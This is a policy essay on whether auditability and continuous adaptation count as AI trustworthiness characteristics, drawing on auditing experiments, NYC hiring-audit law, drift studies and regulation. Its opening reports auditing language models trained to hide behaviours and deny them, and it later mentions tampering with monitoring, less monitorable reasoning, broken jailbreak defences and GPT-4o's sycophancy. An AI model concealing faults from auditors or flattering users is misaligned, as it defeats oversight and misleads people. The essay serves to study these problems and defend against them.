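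With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model many pieces of raw text to continue, outside the usual conversation format, so it needed no access to the model's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but did slightly worse than plain chat on the models trained most thoroughly not to confess. One of these tools, meant to make the model more honest, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because models admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

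These results show how well one auditor used its tools, not how much the tools could reveal. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available now. When Sheshadri and colleagues offered it a simpler version of the raw-text tool, the agent never used that tool in two thirds of the runs. A better auditor might get more from the internals. Still, a developer doesn't make an audit much more rigorous by giving its model's weights to an auditor who can't interpret them. Even the best query tools needed more access than a normal chat window allows, so the terms of black-box access matter too.

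In the same experiment, averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on one type of model and 22.2% on another. Both types began as the same language model and had the same 14 behaviours. They differed only in how the researchers had trained them to show the behaviours and not to confess to them. This result matters more for the list because it shows that auditability depends partly on the model, as well as on the auditor and her access.

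### What New York City's audit duty produced

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to select staff must have the tools independently audited every year and publish the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment practice treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the city's law doesn't forbid ratios that low.

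Later that year, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the software. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time.

Outsiders can't tell whether the roughly 95% of employers with no report broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. An employer with no report might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be hiding a bad result. The paper calls this ambiguity "null compliance".

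Suspiciously few of the impact ratios in the published reports, nine of 386, were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, score that low. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Clients had a motive to withhold a bad ratio, because it could be used against them in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's fines.

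Access was also a problem, because the law made employers responsible for having their hiring software audited. Most employers lease that software, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the model works.

The study covers the law's first few months and employers recruiting mostly for professional jobs, so its figures may not represent the whole city. But a state review from December 2025 suggests that enforcement didn't improve much. The State Comptroller judged it "ineffective" and criticised the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that, among 32 companies, the city had flagged one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations.

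### Illinois and graded audits

Illinois will require developers of the most advanced AI models, who can open their own systems to auditors, to undergo an annual audit by an independent third party. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the law on 6 July 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the audit requirement starting a year later. California and New York also regulate these developers, but their laws don't require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

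An annual audit could mean anything from two weeks of queries to permanent on-site inspectors. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish between such audits. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, as they acknowledge.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Estimated cost | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Any intentional concealment |
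| 2, moderate | Months | Some internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Every model, and any decision the auditor wants to examine | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

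They recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 weren't feasible when they wrote in January 2026. Some of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from a bigger market for audits, so their case for more auditing deserves some caution. The scheme is useful anyway, because its definition of each level includes what that level can't detect.

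Models' written reasoning, one kind of evidence at level 1, has already become a less dependable record of how they reach their answers, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

The scheme also guards against an audit that describes one model accurately but misleads readers about the company as a whole. An auditor might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well protected, while staff use a more powerful internal version with fewer safeguards. At the scheme's higher levels, the auditor would examine both versions.

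### Objections to listing it

Making a system more auditable gives people more reason to rely on it, unlike making it more general. Over time, suppliers that expect inspections have more reason to look for faults, and outsiders are more likely to catch the ones they miss. Opening a triage model to inspectors doesn't itself help the model detect heart attacks, so auditability could be seen as a means rather than a merit. But the same objection applies to transparency, which NIST lists while acknowledging that a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair.

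Companies worry more about leaks. Someone who copies a model's weights can use it without the developer's safeguards, and an auditor who works for several companies could carry secrets between them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses remotely on the developer's computers, or bringing them on site under confidentiality rules like those financial auditors follow. They add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them.

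These replies are a partial answer, but the technical work is unfinished. Certain combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights she isn't allowed to copy. One system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests has been tried with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

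Auditability also conflicts with privacy. To make every urgency level checkable, the hospital has to keep each patient's data together with the model's output, and a thief could steal those records. The hospital could limit the harm by deleting names and setting an expiry date, but this would make old decisions harder to check.

The most serious worry, which Casper and colleagues themselves raise, is that a weak audit can increase public trust on false grounds and spare a system the scrutiny it needs. New York's published reports may have done this, if bad results went unpublished. Printing the audit's level on the report helps, because "no problem found in three weeks of queries" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than "independently audited". It doesn't help when a report is never published, so a law also has to require publication, or at least delivery to a regulator, whatever the result.

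### The case for a narrow entry

Auditability does well on the admission test set out earlier. The characteristics already on the list don't cover it, since the supplier with the 200-page description could satisfy NIST's definition of transparency while making its claims impossible to check. Auditability can also change a decision. If two triage models have the same reported detection rate, a hospital has good reason to choose the one whose rate an outsider has reproduced.

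Auditability can also be verified, by planting faults and counting how many an auditor finds. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) shows how one might do this for medical software. The researchers hid flaws in models that predict patients' outcomes and gave the auditor, the language model GPT-6 Astra, only a calculator for querying them. They also hid the code that added each flaw, so the auditor couldn't read it. A supplier could run the same kind of test on its own product. If an auditor with a given level of access finds 14 of 20 planted flaws, buyers learn roughly how far to trust a clean report. The test should also include some unflawed models, because otherwise an auditor that reported a flaw every time would get a perfect score.

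Auditability is only partly a characteristic of the system. The system's part includes records, stored versions and testing interfaces, as well as whatever made some of the *AuditBench* models harder to investigate than others. The auditor's independence and skill should go on the separate list for organisations, together with accountability.

With that limit, auditability deserves an entry of its own. Leaving it under accountability or transparency makes it too easy for a supplier to name a responsible manager, publish a long document and say nothing about whether anyone can check the system. But nobody should average it with the other characteristics, because being easy to inspect doesn't make up for unfairness that an inspection reveals. It would be better to use the entry to qualify the others. Next to each figure, the supplier would state which version of the system it applies to, who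 has checked it and with what access. The hospital could then see, for example, that outsiders had reproduced the detection rate for heart attacks, but that it had only the supplier's word on privacy.

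## Whether continuous adaptation to new research should be a characteristic

When outsiders reproduce the triage model's detection rate, they confirm it only for the time of their test. Months later, the hospital may have different patients, the supplier may have updated the model, and researchers may have discovered a fault nobody knew to look for. One response is to require trustworthy systems to keep adapting to new research.

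### What is supposed to adapt

People who ask for continuous adaptation can have quite different things in mind:

- System change: the AI system itself changes, because it learns while in use or because its developer updates it.
- Developer upkeep: the organisation behind the system keeps its safeguards and tests in step with research, whether or not the system changes.
- Framework revision: a body such as NIST revises the document that tells everyone else what to check.

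How often a supplier changes a model doesn't show whether the supplier keeps up with new research. A supplier could retrain a triage model every night without following the research, or leave it unchanged for five years while testing it each month for newly published faults.

The US Intelligence Community, a group of federal agencies, made the clearest commitment to developer upkeep in the six AI ethics principles it adopted in 2020. In the last principle, "Informed by Science and Technology", the agencies promise to engage with the wider scientific community and use advances in research. All six principles contain the words "we will" and concern the agencies' own conduct. They don't specify how soon a new finding should affect a system, so an outsider would struggle to show that an agency had broken this promise. ITI pointed NIST to these principles in 2021 as useful background, not as a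 proposal for a new characteristic.

Barrett and colleagues at Berkeley mainly wanted NIST to stay in close contact with researchers in AI safety, security and capabilities, and to update its framework as those fields progressed. They had an interest in this recommendation, because the researchers they suggested included those at their own three centres. But they also asked NIST to explain how often it would make updates, under what conditions and by what criteria, which is sensible regardless of that interest. As for changes in the systems themselves, they recommended monitoring for new risks from systems that continually learn.

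### The dispute over a "living document"

In the Federal Register, NIST called its framework a living document and said that some aspects of trustworthiness might not be ready for the first edition. The Future of Life Institute feared that this could become an excuse for leaving uncertain risks unmanaged until a later edition. It proposed adding an attribute to the framework: "Effectively communicate novel AI trustworthiness research and means for managing uncertainty." At a minimum, NIST would tell people about a possible risk, even if it could say only that the risk needs more attention. The institute's model was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which issues safety alerts about medicines and medical devices as information comes in.

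ITI took nearly the opposite view. It welcomed leaving out topics that weren't "sufficiently ripe", suggested that NIST might leave out some risks too, and worried about stifling innovation, but it wanted NIST to state up front that some risks were still unknown. Both organisations wanted NIST to acknowledge the gaps, but they disagreed about what developers should do about them in the meantime.

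Version 1.0 keeps the "living document" attribute but omits both the disputed sentence and the institute's addition. NIST does ask organisations to document any risks or characteristics that they can't or won't measure, and to consider how to track risks that have no metric yet. This partly addresses the institute's concern, but it leaves the work to each organisation. The institute wanted NIST to communicate such risks because a small hospital, for example, can't document a risk it has never heard of.

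NIST also answered some of Berkeley's questions about procedure. It numbers major and minor revisions and planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, five years after publication. The current revision began sooner, partly because the White House instructed NIST to remove certain topics. A living document can therefore change for reasons that have little to do with research.

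### Models that get worse without changing

The main argument for adaptation is that a system can decay even if nobody touches it. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this by imitating what happens after a developer releases a model. They trained a model on one year of data and tested it, then tested it again on data from some time later. They repeated this thousands of times with random dates and compared the errors:

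relative error = mean squared error later ÷ mean squared error at the time of training

Suppose a model that predicts waiting times starts with a mean squared error of 100, which means it is typically wrong by about 10 minutes. A year later, its mean squared error is 225, and it is typically wrong by about 15 minutes. Its relative error is then 225/100, or 2.25, compared with 1 for a model that hadn't aged.

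Vela and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets, and quality fell over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so a sudden event in the data can't explain the result. Some models declined gradually, while others failed abruptly after performing well for a long time. On one dataset, a neural network began to deteriorate after a year, but a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. A hospital that monitored only the incoming data could not have told which model needed attention.

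The 91% figure is a poor guide to how often medical AI degrades. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays and 11 concerned share prices. Only four came from hospitals, and the models for those predicted how long patients would wait for an examination, not how ill they were. *High Time for Pathology AI* also warns that the figure doesn't estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

More recent medical papers give clearer reasons to expect trouble. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. If the emergency department buys monitors that read blood pressure five points higher, the triage model's inputs change, which is dataset drift. If a new treatment makes one kind of chest pain much less dangerous, patients with the same readings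 should get a lower urgency level, which is concept drift. Staff interviewed for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* commonly reported problems with drift, which even a change of laboratory hardware can cause.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a widely used program for predicting sepsis produced more alerts, which probably disrupted care, according to *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. *Validation is not enough* criticises the habit of treating one good validation as evidence that a model will stay reliable.

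Detecting decay isn't easy, however. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that US and European regulators urge hospitals to monitor performance but don't specify how. The most direct method compares predictions with patients' outcomes, which the hospital may not know. If the triage model gives a man level 5, and he goes home and later has a heart attack in another city, he may never appear in the monthly count.

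### Tests that stop being informative

Tests also go out of date. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Part of the rise is because the later model could use tools. Still, a regulator who wrote rules in early 2025 based on the conclusion that AI fails nearly all expert questions would have had to rewrite them within two years.

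These scores come from different models, though. A model that got 8% in 2025 would presumably still get about 8%, so its result is still valid. Any general conclusion that people drew from the early scores is out of date.

An old model's safety results can become outdated more directly, because attackers learn new methods. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 recent defences meant to stop people from tricking language models into harmful behaviour. Most had originally appeared to block nearly every attack, but when the same, unchanged defences faced stronger attacks designed for each one, most failed more than 90% of the time.

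### Updates that undo what a test established

The argument against adaptation starts from the same fact, that a test result describes one version. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how adaptation can go wrong. It was meant partly to make better use of user feedback and fresher data. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its pre-release checks and decided to launch the update.

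The episode is evidence against changing systems carelessly, but it supports asking developers to keep up with research. Sharma, Tong and colleagues had already reported in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. A developer that updated its tests as new research came out could have had a sycophancy test ready by 2025.

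Stability is also a reason to rely on a system, because people learn its weaknesses. Suppose the triage model makes 60 mistakes per 1,000 patients, and the nurses, who have used it for two years and know what it tends to get wrong, catch three quarters of them. An update cuts the mistakes to 50, of which 20 are of familiar kinds and 30 are of new kinds. The nurses still catch three quarters of the familiar ones but only a fifth of the new ones, so the number they miss rises from 15 to 29.

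| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per 1,000 patients | 60 | 50 |
| Mistakes the nurses catch | 45 | 15 + 6 = 21 |
| Mistakes that affect patients | 15 | 29 |

The update makes the model more accurate but nearly doubles the harm, at least until the nurses learn how the new version behaves. These numbers are invented, but *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments showing that a more accurate update can make people and AI perform worse together.

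New findings can also be wrong or incomplete. The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke were new research when they appeared, and a developer that had quickly replaced an older safeguard with one of them might have ended up less safe. Similarly, a hospital group could have chosen its triage model based on a 2021 finding that accuracy at one site predicts accuracy at others, and later work on distribution shift would have given it reason to regret the choice. Requiring developers to adopt new research is therefore risky, and it is much safer to require them to check whether it applies to their systems. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly advises departments to investigate the cause of drift first, and treats retraining as only one option.

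### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have looked for ways to let a system change without losing the assurance that earlier tests provided. In the United States, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans for medical devices in December 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI two years later. If a supplier wanted one for the triage model, it would work roughly like this:

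1. The supplier describes each change it expects to make. For example, it will retrain the model once a year on new records from the same kind of emergency department. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use, so the supplier couldn't use the plan to turn the model into a tool for choosing treatments.
2. It writes a protocol for each change, covering how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. The protocol includes pass marks, such as detecting at least 98% of heart attacks with no loss of more than one percentage point for any large group of patients.
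3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises both, the supplier may make the listed changes without applying again each time.
5. When the supplier retrains the model, it follows the protocol, keeps records and tells users what has changed.
6. If the new version misses a pass mark, the supplier can't release it under the plan. A significant change that isn't in the plan will generally need a new application.

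*AEGIS*, a proposed system for governing medical AI that changes after sale, shows what the pass marks might look like. The researchers assessed a sepsis model 11 times on the same 4,067 patients. The system rejects any version with a sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model catches, below 0.65. A version goes to clinical review if its sensitivity is below 0.66 or if it correctly clears fewer than 60% of patients without sepsis. A separate score triggers an alarm when the incoming data have drifted too far. A minimum of 0.65 would let a model miss 35% of sepsis cases, and the paper presents its results as a demonstration of governance, not of a model fit for patients.

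Reusing the same test patients makes versions easy to compare, but it gives a supplier many chances to be lucky. Suppose it tries 20 updates that are no better than the current model, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by accident:

Pr[ at least one looks better ] = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

(This treats the 20 results as independent.) A change plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh cases for the final test.

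These plans work well for yearly retraining, which a supplier can foresee. They work less well for new research, because nobody can write a protocol for a fault that researchers haven't discovered. For example, a plan for GPT-4o with no test for sycophancy would have allowed the April update.

### "State of the art" in European law

The EU's AI Act treats planned changes in a similar way. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the developer didn't plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications. Developers also have to guard against feedback loops in such systems. For example, if patients whom a triage model rates as urgent get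 more tests, doctors will find more illness in them, and a model that learns from those diagnoses may become overconfident in its ratings.

The Act keeps up with research in a separate way, by requiring developers of high-risk systems to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when meeting its requirements. As accepted methods improve, developers have to do more to comply, and Parliament doesn't have to amend the Act. The words "generally acknowledged" exclude a result that appeared last week, which protects developers from acting on mistaken findings but also delays their response to correct ones. Harmonised standards could add to the delay, since a developer that follows one is presumed to conform even if researchers have found a better test since the committee wrote it.

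Another provision gives suppliers a reason to avoid change. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will fall under them only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities face stricter terms. A supplier with an old triage model for private hospitals might therefore postpone a worthwhile redesign.

### Duties to review safeguards

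For the most advanced models, lawmakers have focused on making developers keep their safety practices up to date. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and their reasons. A state department must also advise each year on whether the law's definitions still reflect technological developments and the scientific literature.

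The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar rule. Developers that sign it agree to assess their safety framework at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The requirement to act sooner matters more because AI can change a lot within a year. The best score on an exam can rise from 8% to 74.2% in less than two years.

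A duty to review safeguards doesn't guarantee better ones. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a change would respond to competition rather than new research, and it could weaken the safeguards. California's requirement to publish reasons is useful because it lets outsiders at least see whether a developer is citing new evidence or a rival's product.

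### Which meaning describes a system

The table applies the admission test for new entries to all three meanings.

| | Not already covered | Belongs to the system | Verifiable | Changes a decision | Makes the system more worthy of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System change | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Developer upkeep | Yes | No | Yes, from dated records | Yes | Usually |
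| Framework revision | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | Only indirectly |

Continuous adaptation describes an AI system only when the system itself changes. Like generality, this kind of adaptation doesn't belong on the list, because more of it doesn't make a model better. Users want a model that keeps working as the world changes, and NIST's list already covers most of this under reliability and resilience. The list omits the ability to restore an earlier version after a bad update, but that belongs under repairability.

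Framework revision is a virtue in NIST, and no supplier can put it in a product.

Developer upkeep is worth assessing, but it belongs on the separate list for organisations, next to accountability and the independence of auditors. NIST did much the same in version 1.0, leaving updating out of its seven characteristics and putting it among the actions it recommends to organisations, which include regularly reassessing their metrics and building continual improvement into updates. The intelligence agencies' principle would also fit on the list for organisations if the agencies added a way to check it.

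One way to measure adaptation to new research is to have the supplier keep a dated log of its responses. Suppose researchers report a new fault in triage models on 1 March. The supplier tests its own model by 10 March, finds that the fault affects patients who take a certain heart drug, warns its hospitals on 12 March and releases a tested correction on 2 April. An auditor could pick 20 published findings and check how long the supplier took to respond to each. Testing a finding and rejecting it with reasons should also count as a good response, so that suppliers aren't rewarded for making hasty changes.

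The list of characteristics needs only a small addition, an expiry condition for every result. The triage model's report might give a detection rate of 98.6% for version 3.2, based on patients from the first half of 2026. The result would expire after a year, or earlier if the supplier changed the model, the hospital replaced its monitors, or the monthly count of missed heart attacks rose above a set limit. The hospital would then treat the figure as a record of past performance until someone repeated the test.
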